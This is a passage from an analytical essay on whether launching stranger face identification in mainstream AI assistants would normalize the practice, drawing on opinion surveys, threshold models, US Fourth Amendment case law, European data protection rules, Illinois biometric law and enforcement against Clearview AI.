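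A company might also influence personal opinions more than the Court did. Tankard said these opinions stayed stable because they are "wrapped up in other views", such as religious ones, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*. By 2015 Americans had argued about same-sex marriage for decades. Few people have a settled position on whether an assistant should name a stranger, and fewer have connected one to their other beliefs. If Tankard's explanation is right, their opinions should be easier to change, in either direction.

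Five months may also be too short for personal attitudes to follow. A longer study, described in the McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias*, compared trends in anti-gay bias before and after states legalized same-sex marriage. Bias was already falling or stable before a state legalized it, and afterward it fell roughly twice as fast. But in the 15 states that had not legalized it themselves, bias rose immediately after the Supreme Court imposed it on them.

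States that legalized early differed in other ways from those that didn't, so we can't attribute the whole contrast to legalization. Even so, the same national decision seems to have been followed by opposite reactions, depending on whether people's own state had already chosen the change. A face identification product would be imposed on the people it identifies, who would far outnumber the users who chose it.

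### Phones, airports and the step to strangers

Hundreds of millions of people already let a machine scan their faces to unlock a phone or board a plane. If familiarity with one use of face recognition makes people accept others, this experience should have made them more accepting of face identification long before any assistant offered it.

Hartzog and colleagues think Apple's Face ID may have helped make face identification more acceptable. They acknowledge that face verification and face identification are different technical tasks, but argue that getting used to verification might "psychologically predispose" people to embrace identification. They don't blame Face ID alone, since the effect would come from many similar features accumulating. In another article, *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, Hartzog goes further and argues that even benign uses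 can set off a dangerous process of normalization, so a ban is the only adequate response.

*Privacy Nicks* offers thin evidence that familiarity with a technology leads people to accept it. It cites several studies, including one on how the public talks about biometrics and another on how it perceives different scenarios for face recognition, as suggesting that people who are more familiar with a technology are more likely to adopt, use and accept it. But people who like a technology also seek it out, which would produce the same pattern even if familiarity had no effect. The pattern also concerns acceptance of the technology that people know, while the normalization argument depends on acceptance spreading from one use to a very different one.

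Acceptance of face recognition may not spread easily from one use to another. When a traveller boards a plane by looking into a camera, the person being scanned gets through the gate faster. When someone uses an AI assistant to identify a stranger, the user benefits while the stranger bears the harm. A traveller who has used the airport system for years has learned that face recognition can be convenient for the person being scanned, but that doesn't help her decide whether strangers should be able to look her up.

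Meta's hasty removal of the NameTag code in 2026 also suggests that acceptance has spread only to a limited extent from everyday face scans to identifying strangers. Apple had introduced Face ID nine years earlier, but whatever effect daily face scans had had on public opinion, Meta was not confident enough to keep the code in place. Without those scans, the reaction might have been even fiercer. Airports have adopted face recognition at different times, so researchers could test this by asking travellers about naming strangers before and after their own airport adopted it, and comparing their answers with those of travellers elsewhere.

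### Why the same launch could do almost nothing or a great deal

A good estimate of how strongly a launch affects the average person would not be enough to predict how far the practice of identifying strangers would spread. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why in 1978 with a model of how people join riots, strikes and fashions. In the model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be doing something before that person does it too. For example, someone with a threshold of 60 joins once 60 others have, and someone with a threshold of 0 will start even if no one else has.

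Suppose each person in a crowd of 100 will use face identification on strangers only after seeing a certain number of others do it, and these thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts. Everyone else needs to see at least two users but sees only one, so nobody else starts.

Now suppose that a company launches a product so convenient that one of the two people with threshold 2 starts using it without waiting for anyone. That makes two users, which is enough for the other person with threshold 2 to join. The third user brings in the person with threshold 3, and so on until all 100 people use the product, even though the company won over only one of them directly.

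In a different crowd, one person has a threshold of 0 and the other 99 have thresholds of 60 or more. The same company converts 20 people outright, twenty times as many as before. The number of users rises to 21 and stays there, because everyone else will start only after at least 60 others have. The company would have to convert at least 59 people before anyone else followed.

In general, if *F*(*n*) is the number of people whose thresholds are *n* or lower, then *n* users in one round lead to *F*(*n*) users in the next, and use settles where *F*(*n*) = *n*. The average threshold is a poor guide to where that point lies. In the first crowd, the result depended on no one having a threshold of exactly 1, which no ordinary survey would have detected.

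A launch might also lower people's thresholds by making the practice look approved. Suppose all 99 reluctant people in the second crowd have a threshold of 60, and the launch converts 20 of them and cuts everyone's threshold by 30. The other 79 now need to see 30 users but see only 21, so none of them join. If people read somewhat more approval into the launch, and it cuts thresholds by 40 instead, those 79 need to see only 20 users, so they all join and use reaches 100% rather than 21%.

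Real crowds are less tidy than the model. People see mostly what their friends do, and here they may not see even that, since looking someone up leaves no visible trace. They would respond to their impression of how many others were doing it, which advertising could push well above the true number. Thresholds also describe what people do rather than what they approve of, and a person may join a practice out of self-defence while still disapproving of it. The model still shows that the effect of a launch depends on how resistance is distributed. This is a reason to doubt both that a launch would be certain to normalize face identification and that one product's failure proves the next will fail.

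### Attitudes to smart glasses in 2026

The best recent evidence on public attitudes is a French survey about smart glasses, the device on which identifying strangers would be easiest. CNIL, the French data protection regulator, commissioned the online survey of 2,128 adults, a representative sample of the population, which ran from 22 to 29 January 2026. *Les Français et les lunettes connectées* (Potéreau and Gouttefangeas, 2026) reports the full results.

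Respondents imagined being near someone wearing smart glasses in public and could choose up to three reactions. Of them, 41% said they would be wary, 30% curious, 24% ill at ease and only 2% reassured. While 58% chose at least one negative reaction, 38% chose at least one positive one. Most (86%) would mind if someone photographed or filmed them with the glasses without telling them, and 81% thought the risk of being photographed or filmed without consent was higher with glasses than with a smartphone.

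Hartzog and colleagues cite smart glasses as an example of norms already shifting. The public turned against Google Glass in 2013, but Meta's glasses, they write, met with "more hype than horror". Judging by the French figures, plenty of the horror remains. Design could also explain part of the change, because Meta's glasses look like Ray-Bans, while Google Glass looked like a gadget.

The survey is less informative about face identification itself. *How do the French view smart glasses?* (Biéri, 2026) also reports that when respondents were asked to pick the two most worrying risks of the glasses, 26% included the identification of passers-by through face recognition. That was well behind photos taken without consent (57%), deepfakes (37%) and data theft (34%). But respondents could pick only two risks, so someone who strongly objected to face identification might still have left it out,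 and the other 74% would not necessarily accept it.

People who had tried smart glasses viewed them more favourably. Among them, 70% wanted to own a pair, compared with 32% of those who hadn't tried them, and 62% chose at least one positive reaction to a nearby wearer. This could be the familiarity effect, but age, sex and enthusiasm for gadgets might explain the whole difference. A quarter of men aged 18 to 24 had tried a pair, compared with 1% of women aged 65 and over. Among all men under 35, most of whom had never worn a pair, 64% chose at least one positive reaction.

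The survey also shows that concern about privacy is widespread but seldom the first thing people think of. Before reading an explanation of smart glasses, respondents who had heard of them gave the words that came to mind, and only about 2% mentioned privacy or intrusion. When respondents later read a statement that the glasses pose a privacy problem, 67% agreed. This may mean that a launch could easily draw attention away from the concern, or that a scandal could easily make people think about it more.

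The 62% who did not want a pair mostly had practical reasons. Of this group, 65% said the glasses would be of no use to them, 49% said they cost too much, and 22% worried about the security of their own data. A company can remove the first two objections with a better and cheaper product, so many of these people might be easy to convert outright, in Granovetter's terms. However, the survey did not offer other people's privacy as a reason, so it can't show how many would refuse because of it.

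In *Smart glasses* (2026), CNIL warned, based on the survey results, that cheap glasses could fill social life with sensors and make constant surveillance seem trivial. The survey does not test that forecast, but it could serve as a baseline for doing so. French respondents answered before any mainstream launch of face identification, so CNIL could repeat the questions after a launch and see whether people who did not use the product had changed their minds.

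A smaller study shows how people reason about these devices. For *The connected gaze*, a report that the EDPB commissioned and released in October, the sociologist Bruna (2026) interviewed 22 people between March and August 2026, seven of them users of the glasses and 15 non-users. Twenty-two interviews are too few to measure how common any view is. Bruna also recruited the users mainly from social media groups devoted to the glasses, so they were probably keener than most users.

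One user who forgot his glasses on a beach walk found his phone a disappointing substitute for sharing exactly what he saw, which is a harmless kind of habituation. More relevant to premise 2, nearly all the interviewees took "connected glasses" to mean Meta's Ray-Ban models. One large company had defined the category for them, as a mainstream launch should do if the normalization argument is right. But those glasses did not come with face identification, so the interviews provide no direct evidence of how people would have reacted if they had.

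Bruna also found people using the glasses to watch one another and to collect evidence in case of a dispute. Bruna notes that the observer and the observed are increasingly the same people, and that non-users stand "between resistance and regret". This suggests that a practice could spread without anyone coming to approve of it. A worker who thinks her manager may be recording her has a reason to record the manager. Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, heard something similar from a human resources director at a Belgian supermarket chain, who worried most about employees, some of them from unions, secretly recording meetings with smart glasses and publishing the footage or using it as leverage. If strangers could look up anyone's name, a cautious person might start looking up strangers too, even while wishing that nobody could.

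### Using a product and condemning some of its uses

Defenders of a launch could reply that people can adopt a technology and still condemn some of its uses. Almost everyone carries a phone with a camera, yet almost everyone still thinks it vile to photograph someone secretly in a changing room. Similarly, people might happily use face identification to recall a colleague's name at a conference, but despise a man who used it to identify a woman in a bar.

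The French survey supports the general point. It found that 36% of respondents wanted smart glasses and 86% would mind someone filming them unawares, so at least 22% of French adults fall into both groups, more than three in five of those who want a pair. Wanting glasses to film a concert or get directions is compatible with wanting other people to ask before filming you, though people in both groups may also be inconsistent, wanting a power for themselves that they would resent in others.

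The theory of contextual integrity strengthens the reply, because it holds that norms govern particular flows of information rather than whole technologies. A launch could make it acceptable to identify people at a trade fair, where they already wear name badges, without changing the norms in bars or train carriages. If so, premise 2 is too broad. It would have to be narrowed to the uses people would come to accept, and the product's popularity alone would not show which uses those are.

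The comparison with cameras has a weakness, because phone camera etiquette developed in public. People could see someone point a phone, object on the spot, and teach each other the limits. CNIL notes that the recording lights on smart glasses have a limited range and don't come on for some uses. A face lookup is even harder to detect, since the user may only glance at the subject and the answer appears on a lens or in an earpiece. In the survey, 91% of respondents wanted to know when someone was filming or photographing with smart glasses. A norm against looking up women in bars could keep nearly everyone's support and still stop very few men, because the women and the people around them would seldom find out that anyone had broken it.

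## How common use could lower what the law protects

If people seldom find out that a stranger has looked them up, social disapproval can do little to stop it, and they have to rely on the law. Premise 3 of the normalization argument is that the law would weaken too. This is plausible for rules that protect whatever privacy a person can reasonably expect, because a change in habits can shrink what they protect. Rules that require consent or forbid an act outright stay the same until a legislature amends them.

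### Privacy from the police

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It restricts the police, but not private individuals or companies such as PimEyes. The police usually need a warrant for anything that counts as a search, but the amendment places no limit on actions that don't count as one.

The modern test for what counts as a search comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which federal agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a telephone booth. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that a search occurs when the government intrudes on a person's actual expectation of privacy and society is prepared to recognize that expectation as "reasonable". The Supreme Court later adopted his wording as its test.

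The U.S. Supreme Court counted the spread of a technology against a person claiming privacy in *California v. Ciraolo* (1986). After an anonymous tip that a man was growing marijuana in a backyard enclosed by two fences, police flew over it in a private plane at 1,000 feet and recognized the plants. The Court held that this was not a search. Because "private and commercial flight in the public airways is routine", the man could not reasonably expect that nobody would see the garden from above.

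Four justices dissented in *California v. Ciraolo 1986*. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that passengers on ordinary flights can't see backyards very well, and that the police had succeeded only because they hired a plane to put them in the right place. If he was right about the facts, the majority let routine air travel justify an unusual use of planes to look into gardens. A court could similarly decide that because millions of people use an assistant to recall a colleague's name, nobody should expect to stay anonymous to the police.

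The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) reached the opposite result, but it also made common use relevant. In 1992 federal agents parked across the street from Danny Kyllo's home in Oregon and pointed a thermal imager at it. The roof and one wall were unusually hot, and the agents concluded, correctly, that Kyllo was growing marijuana under lamps. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that this was a search. Under his rule, police search a home when they use technology to learn something about its interior that they could otherwise have learned only by going in, at least if the technology "is not in general public use".

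Scalia wanted to stop technology from eroding the privacy of the home, but that last condition seems to allow such erosion once enough people own the device. Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that the majority did not indicate how much use counts as general. He also called the criterion "somewhat perverse", because the threat to privacy will probably grow as intrusive equipment becomes easier to get. Scalia replied in a footnote that this quarrel was with *Ciraolo*, and declined to re-examine the point because thermal imaging was plainly not routine. Thermal cameras that plug into a phone have since gone on sale for a few hundred dollars, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on whether police may now point them at houses without a warrant.

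### Police face identification before and after a launch

Suppose police photograph a demonstration, run the faces through a search service without a warrant, and charge one of the people they identify. The defendant's lawyer argues that the face search violated the Fourth Amendment.

The prosecutor has a strong reply even before any mainstream launch. *Facial Recognition Technology and Law*, a Congressional Research Service report, explains that government observation of people in public is generally not a search. In 1973 the Supreme Court remarked that nobody can reasonably expect his face to be "a mystery to the world". The defence lawyer would answer that seeing a face is different from knowing whose it is. People in a crowd expect that strangers, including police officers, can't name them, and hardly any members of the public have a tool that can.

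After a launch, the lawyer can no longer make that last point. The prosecutor can now argue that people at demonstrations routinely use their glasses to identify one another, so the defendant accepted the risk by going out with an uncovered face. It would also seem odd to forbid a detective to do what anyone else can. *Katz's Imperfect Circle* (2024), a conference presentation on the Katz test, lists among the problems the test could cause that old rulings might keep police from using a technology that has since become common, and so protect Fourth Amendment rights too much.

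The launch would matter less for the least and most intrusive police uses of face identification. If an officer photographs one man outside a bar and looks him up, his lawyer would probably lose even today, so the launch could remove little protection. If police use a city's cameras to follow him for a month, his lawyer has a better argument, because in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Court required a warrant for phone records that revealed a person's movements over days. An assistant that names someone across a room doesn't reveal a month of movements, so its popularity would be weak evidence that people expect to be tracked. The launch would matter more for the demonstration, which falls between these cases, because the law there is unsettled and a consumer product would do roughly what the police did.

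The U.S. Supreme Court's most recent decision in this area, *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), makes the *Ciraolo* argument somewhat harder to win. Police investigating a bank robbery had obtained from Google the locations of phones near the bank. The Court held in June that this was a search, even though the data on the defendant covered only about two hours. The government had argued that most people chose not to turn on Google's location history, so those who did had given up their privacy voluntarily. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion criticized letting the answer depend on participation rates, because no one could say whether the line should be at 50% of users opting in, 75%, or some other share.

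Judges who share that view may be just as reluctant to consider how many people own face-naming glasses. However, Kagan was discussing whether people had given up control of their own records. Smartphones record their own users' movements, and the Court has treated the phones' popularity as a reason to protect those users, since hardly anyone can get by without one. Face search is instead popular with people observing others. *Ciraolo* also concerned how common a 
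technology was among observers, and *Chatrie* did not overrule it.

Lawyers disagree about where this leaves face recognition. NACDL, an association of American defence lawyers, argues in *Chatrie v. United States* that the ruling should also cover networks of cameras that read licence plates, including cameras that can recognize people. But Reason's *No warrant, no suspicion, no problem* (2026) reported that by September courts were still not applying the Fourth Amendment's rules to searches of one such network, run by the company Flock. Lopez (2026), in *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning*, thinks courts will very likely let police keep using face recognition to some extent, because it helps solve serious crimes. Judges usually consider a search after it has turned up evidence, when the defendant before them is probably guilty.

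The *Katz* test may not last. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but would abandon *Katz* and ask whether police had examined a person's own "papers and effects". Under that approach, the number of people using face search wouldn't matter, but it is far from clear that a numerical representation of someone's face, computed by a company from a public photo, would count as that person's property. *Facial Recognition and the Fourth Amendment* (Doktor, 2021) also observes that the Court has been reluctant to set firm rules for police technology. A prediction about any one case therefore depends heavily on which judges hear it.

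Some limits on police face recognition don't depend on people's expectations of privacy, so launching face identification in AI assistants would not change them. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let a man sue a detective who had allegedly arrested him for cheque fraud on the basis of a face match alone. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). New Jersey's highest court ruled in June that the state must disclose any use of face recognition in its investigation of a defendant, according to EPIC's *Face Surveillance & Biometrics*. Both rules concern how reliable a match is and whether a defendant can challenge it, which would matter just as much if everyone had the technology.

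A launch could also help the police without changing any doctrine. In *Chatrie*, the police got a warrant for the location data because Google, not a court, required one. Lopez reports that Google objected that 3,000 warrants signed by judges were too broad, and that police didn't pursue 2,500 of those. Google later moved the data onto users' devices, so police could no longer get it from the company. The developer of an assistant with face search, by contrast, would hold a huge gallery, and perhaps a log of who had looked up whom, and police could ask for both.

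### How quickly expectations change

The *Ciraolo* argument depends on people's expectations of privacy adapting to what goes on around them. Many judges and scholars have similarly worried that the Fourth Amendment test is circular if it protects what people expect and people expect what courts have told them to expect. A government could then announce a new kind of surveillance, wait for everyone to get used to it, and carry it out without a warrant.

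In *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (2017), Kugler and Strahilevitz tested whether people's expectations of privacy follow the law. Their test case was *Riley v. California* (2014), in which the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone. The ruling should have changed expectations if any decision could, because it was clear, unanimous, surprising and widely reported.

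They surveyed four separate samples of American adults, matched to the census on traits such as age and sex. Respondents read about a man's arrest and a list of things the police might do, such as opening his backpack or reading his text messages. For each, they judged whether he would reasonably expect it and whether the police could do it without a warrant. Other questions covered technologies such as face recognition software that checks fans entering the Super Bowl against images of known terrorists.

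| | Two weeks before *Riley* | One week after | One year after | Two years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 700 | 751 | 1,399 | 1,294 |
| Privacy expected in a phone (1 to 5) | 2.79 | 3.00 | 2.74 | 2.78 |
| Share of phone searches thought to need a warrant | 66% | 72% | 66% | 65% |
| Privacy expected from face recognition at a stadium (1 to 5) | 2.67 | 2.69 | 2.56 | 2.47 |

Expectations of privacy in phones rose slightly after the ruling and returned to their earlier level within a year. The rise came entirely from the 40% of respondents who said they had heard of the ruling. Expectations about physical searches did not change significantly, so even people who had noticed the ruling didn't conclude that they had more privacy in general.

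This is good evidence against the idea that people quickly absorb whatever a court decides. At the end of the survey, Kugler and Strahilevitz told respondents what the Court had decided and asked about phones again. Among those who hadn't known of the ruling, the average score rose from 2.83 to 3.67, four times the rise that news of the ruling had produced in the public. Laboratory studies that describe a behaviour as common and then immediately ask whether people approve of it may exaggerate the effect of launching face identification in the same way.

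The study is less reassuring about face identification. *Riley* gave people more privacy, and Kugler and Strahilevitz acknowledge that people might react differently to losing some. They also say expectations could shift over five or ten years if the public noticed a change in police practice and came to see it as normal. They doubt this happens often, because most people never see the police search anyone. That reasoning applies less well to a consumer product, because people would know about the feature and many would have it on their phones, even if the lookups themselves were hard to spot.

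The face recognition answers also fell, from 2.67 to 2.47, as the normalization argument predicts, without a ruling to prompt the change. The drop was small but statistically significant. Growing familiarity with the technology might explain it, but so might the terrorist attacks in Paris and California in late 2015, since the question mentioned terrorists. Expectations about police secretly turning on a suspect's webcam fell slightly more, which suggests that respondents had become more willing to trust the police in general.

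Even if public expectations of privacy stayed the same, they might not protect anyone, because judges rarely check what they are. Scott-Hayward and Fradella (2025) studied how lawyers cite empirical privacy research in Fourth Amendment briefs and how courts respond, and found that few courts had embraced the research. The majority in *Ciraolo* relied on its own sense that flying was routine. If judges read about a popular face search every week, and perhaps use it themselves, they may conclude that society no longer expects anonymity while surveys show that most people still do.

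Judges can also decline to lower the protection even if people stop expecting privacy. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court imagined the government announcing on television that it would enter all homes without warrants. People might then stop expecting privacy at home, the Court wrote, but judges should ask what privacy they ought to have. A court could use this reasoning to reject the prosecutor's argument about the demonstration, but it would not have to.

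### Rules for companies

People's right to sue each other over privacy also depends on custom. In most American states, people can sue someone who intrudes on their private affairs in a way that would be "highly offensive to a reasonable person". Under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of judge-made law, protection against the publication of private facts is relative to "the customs of the time and place". If naming strangers became ordinary, a jury might find it less offensive. However, the Restatement already allows people to watch or photograph someone on a public street, so a woman whom a fellow passenger identifies would struggle to win even now. As with a single police lookup, launching face identification could therefore reduce her legal protection only a little.

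Part of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) works similarly. A company needs a legal basis for using personal data. One such basis is the company's "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the rights of the people concerned. The regulation's preamble says companies should consider what those people reasonably expect. Wide use of face identification could lead people to expect it, which would make it easier for companies to defend.

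It would seldom help them, though, because Article 9 of the GDPR separately prohibits using biometric data to uniquely identify someone unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Legitimate interests is not on the list. The exception most relevant to a commercial product is explicit consent, and a woman on a train has not given it just because the other passengers accept face search.

Common use might still affect how courts read another exception, for data that a person has "manifestly made public". A company could argue that anyone who posts a photo, knowing that face search is common, has in effect published their faceprint. European regulators hold that publishing a photo doesn't publish the biometric data someone can extract from it. That is the better reading, since people post photos for reasons like showing friends a holiday, but a court could interpret the exception differently.

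The EU's AI Act leaves less room for argument. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras. The ban would apply to such a database even if most Europeans wanted to use it. It covers how a company collects faces and does not mention naming people, so a social network that used photos its own members had uploaded might not be covered. The company would still need those members' explicit consent under Article 9 of the GDPR. Even so, the ban is a bigger obstacle to a developer such as OpenAI, which has no social network the size of Meta's, than to Meta.

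Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 doesn't depend on expectations either. Before a private company collects a scan of someone's face geometry, it must tell them in writing that it is doing so and why, and get a written release. Someone scanned without permission can sue without proving further harm, even if they never minded being identified. They can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly.

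Premise 3 is therefore weakest for the laws that most restrict face search services. A change in what people find acceptable would not by itself loosen Article 9, the scraping ban or the Illinois act. Regulators might enforce them less eagerly, but companies would still be breaking them, and individuals could still sue under the Illinois act.

### Who is responsible for a lookup

These European rules mostly bind organizations, so the legal position of someone who uses an assistant to identify a stranger is less clear. The GDPR does not apply to people engaged in a "purely personal or household activity". In its October 2026 statement on smart glasses, the EDPB gives the examples of a user who shares a photo only with a family member or friend and one who uses the glasses for translation in a private setting.

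A man who learns a fellow passenger's name and keeps it to himself seems to have a reasonable claim to the exemption, though the statement doesn't mention such a case. He would lose the exemption if he posted her name on a public social media account or looked her up as a sales prospect. The EDPB stresses that regulators should read the exemption narrowly and judge each case on its facts, and that users may be breaking other laws, including criminal ones. Still, if private curiosity is exempt, the GDPR would do little to discourage individual users, and lookups could become very common without most of them violating the GDPR.

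The company that supplies the answer gets no such exemption. Under the GDPR, whoever decides why and how to process personal data is a "controller" and must comply with the regulation. According to the EDPB, the provider of an AI service for smart glasses may be a controller, notably when it analyses an image showing other people to answer a user's question about the surroundings. Providers also can't rely on users to inform bystanders. If an assistant compared a passenger's face with a gallery, its provider would have to satisfy Article 9 and would need her explicit consent, which it has no practical way of getting. The provider would have a better defence if the feature ran entirely on the user's phone and searched a gallery the user had put together, because it could then argue that it had only supplied a tool.

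The board also thinks that it is hard to get bystanders' consent, and that companies would find it "particularly difficult" to use legitimate interests to justify training AI on images of them (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers to meet GDPR duties*). Rijo notes that the board's statement offers preliminary reflections and binds no particular company. But it shows that European regulators were not relaxing their position in late 2026, even though smart glasses had become much more common.

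### When users become a constituency

A legislature could change any of these rules, including the ones that don't depend on expectations. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), by the law professor Eugene Volokh, describes several ways one decision can make a later one more likely, even if many supporters of the first oppose the second. The paper is mainly about decisions by legislators, voters and judges, but some of the mechanisms would also work if the first step were a product launch.

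One of them is a fall in cost. A city that already has cameras to deter street crime can add face recognition for much less than the whole system would cost to build. Similarly, a company that has built a gallery of people who opted in to being found could add everyone else fairly cheaply. Legislators would then be deciding whether to allow a finished product rather than a speculative one.

Attitudes could also change. Most voters don't have time to study every issue, so they may take legality as a sign that something is all right. If face identification launched and no authority stopped it, people might conclude that naming strangers is all right, and a later bill to relax a consent rule would look less radical to them.

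The mechanism that best fits premise 3 is a shift in political power. In Volokh's example, a gun control law that reduces the number of gun owners also reduces the number of voters who will oppose the next restriction. Launching face identification in a mainstream AI assistant could instead increase opposition to restrictions, by creating millions of users who would lose something if a legislature banned the feature.

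*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017), by Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry, explains how companies exploit this. The title refers to businesses that make changing the law a significant part of their plan, such as Uber and Airbnb. These companies often start in a legal grey area, grow until they are "too big to ban", and then mobilize their customers. In 2015, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limiting the growth of ride-hailing. Uber added a "de Blasio" view to its app that showed how long users might wait for a car under the plan, and invited them to write to the city. The city dropped the proposal. Pollman and Barry argue that the strategy works best for well-funded companies with mass appeal that can grow quickly, especially when they challenge state and local laws through politics rather than in court.

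A large AI developer would have the money, the audience and a way to message users directly. Illinois's act is also a state law, the kind of target Pollman and Barry have in mind. The people being identified would be hard to organize. They would outnumber users at first, but most would never learn that anyone had looked them up, so they would have no particular incident to complain about.

The comparison with Uber is weak in other ways. Customers who needed a ride to work would have noticed a limit on Uber every day, whereas most people would want a stranger's name only occasionally. They might also be embarrassed to tell a legislator why they wanted it. A legislature could also ban face identification without banning the assistant, so users would keep nearly everything they liked about the product. When Facebook shut down its face recognition system in 2021, more than a third of its daily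 users had opted in, yet no user campaign close to Uber's scale tried to save it. Uber's success was also temporary, since New York capped ride-hailing vehicles in 2018.

The users most likely to influence legislators are those who would rely on the feature. Blind people who used it to know who had entered a room would lose a great deal from a ban, and few politicians would want to be seen taking it away from them. A company could feature these users in its campaign while seeking a rule that let everyone identify anyone. Legislators could respond with a narrow exception for disabled people, but they would have to define it, and the company would have reason to argue that the definition was too strict.

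Businesses that had built face identification into their work may influence the law even more than consumers. The closest example is from Illinois, where many employers had adopted fingerprint scanners for tasks such as clocking in. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that a company broke the biometric law each time it scanned a worker without proper consent. White Castle, a hamburger chain that scanned employees' fingerprints to let them see their pay stubs, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. After businesses lobbied for relief, the legislature amended the act in 2024 so that a person could recover damages only once for repeated scans by the same company.

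Common use thus helped weaken a biometric law, though not quite in the way the normalization argument describes. Employers sought the change because they faced enormous damages, and nobody had to persuade the public that scanning workers was acceptable. The legislature kept the consent requirement and reduced only the damages for violating it. Shops and hotels that had come to depend on an assistant to recognize visitors could seek similar relief through their lobbyists.

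## How a mainstream launch could relieve pressure on Clearview AI and PimEyes

Premise 4 of the normalization argument is that if a large developer launched face identification, Clearview AI and PimEyes, which already identify strangers, would lose some of their stigma and face less legal pressure. Less pressure would help them only if the current pressure constrains them. European regulators have issued extensive orders against Clearview, but there is little sign that it has obeyed them. In the United States, a single settlement closed most of Clearview's private market.

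### Fines that Clearview has not paid

In October 2022 CNIL, the French regulator, fined Clearview €20 million and ordered it to stop collecting data on people in France without a legal basis and to delete what it had. Clearview had two months to show that it had complied but sent nothing, according to EDPB's *Facial recognition*. CNIL had threatened a penalty of €100,000 a day, The Business Post's *France punishes Clearview AI for failing to pay fine* reports, and in April 2023 it added €5.2 million, equal to 52 days of that penalty. A CNIL spokesperson confirmed to TechCrunch, in *France privacy watchdog fines Clearview again for failing to comply*, that the company had paid none of it.

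Other European regulators had much the same experience. Clearview has ignored a total of about €100 million in fines, according to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*. In May 2023, Austria's regulator found that the company had broken the GDPR, but ordered it only to erase the complainant's data and appoint an EU representative. Clearview reportedly held over 30 billion face images at the time, according to the EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023). It now claims more than 70 billion, so the gallery has more than doubled since the first fines.

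Clearview can ignore European regulators because it has no office in the EU and, as far as anyone knows, no assets there for them to seize. In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. Some GDPR breaches are crimes in Austria, and The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) notes that the case could set a precedent if prosecutors take it up. Unlike a fine that regulators can't collect, a criminal case could affect the managers personally by making it risky for them to visit Europe.

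The British case could matter more to Clearview than all the fines. In 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined the company £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice requiring it to delete data on UK residents. Burt reports that Clearview has argued in court that a deletion order could end its business. Clearview may be exaggerating to persuade the judges, but a scraped photo rarely shows where the person in it lives, so the company might have to delete far more than photos of UK residents to be sure of complying.

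The courts have spent four years considering whether the ICO had the power to act against Clearview. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that it did not. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025, accepting three of the regulator's four grounds of appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). It held that the law also applies to a company whose processing relates to monitoring by someone else, as its summary of *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) explains. Clearview therefore couldn't avoid the law by arguing that its police customers did the monitoring.

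The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge over three days in October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) lists the three questions before the court: whether Clearview itself monitors people in the UK, whether its processing relates to its customers' monitoring, and whether working for foreign governments exempts it. The charity Privacy International, intervening on the ICO's side, argued that Clearview must lose if the answer to the first question is yes. Even if Clearview loses, a lower tribunal would still have to decide whether the fine and the order were justified.

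### What American litigation changed

In the United States, Clearview once sold to private companies that wanted to identify people in surveillance footage. A suit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in Illinois has changed what Clearview does more than any other legal action. It ended in May 2022 with a settlement and a permanent injunction that bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with the Illinois biometric privacy act. Hamilton (2026), writing for the federal appeals court in Chicago in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, notes that the company's only customers since then have been government agencies and their contractors.

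The settlement also required Clearview to let Illinois residents opt out. When other states passed privacy laws, Clearview either offered their residents an opt-out or stopped doing business there. New Yorkers still had no opt-out when Hamilton wrote, though the state senate had passed a biometric privacy bill in June 2026.

A separate class action sought money for everyone in the United States whose biometric data is or was in the gallery. The mediator, a retired federal judge, said Clearview could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars. The two sides therefore agreed that the class would receive the equivalent of a 23% stake in the company if it went public or was sold. At Clearview's estimated value of $225 million in January 2024, the stake was worth about $52 million. A court-appointed official could instead demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's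 approval. The settlement placed no new limits on Clearview's business.

A district court approved the deal in March 2025, but the appeals court threw it out in July 2026 because of how it divided the shares. Illinois residents would get ten each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one, yet the people who would get one had no separate representation. The judges saw nothing inherently wrong with paying the class in equity or leaving Clearview's business alone, so a new settlement could look much like the old one. Hamilton also wrote that the objectors had not identified any statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violate.

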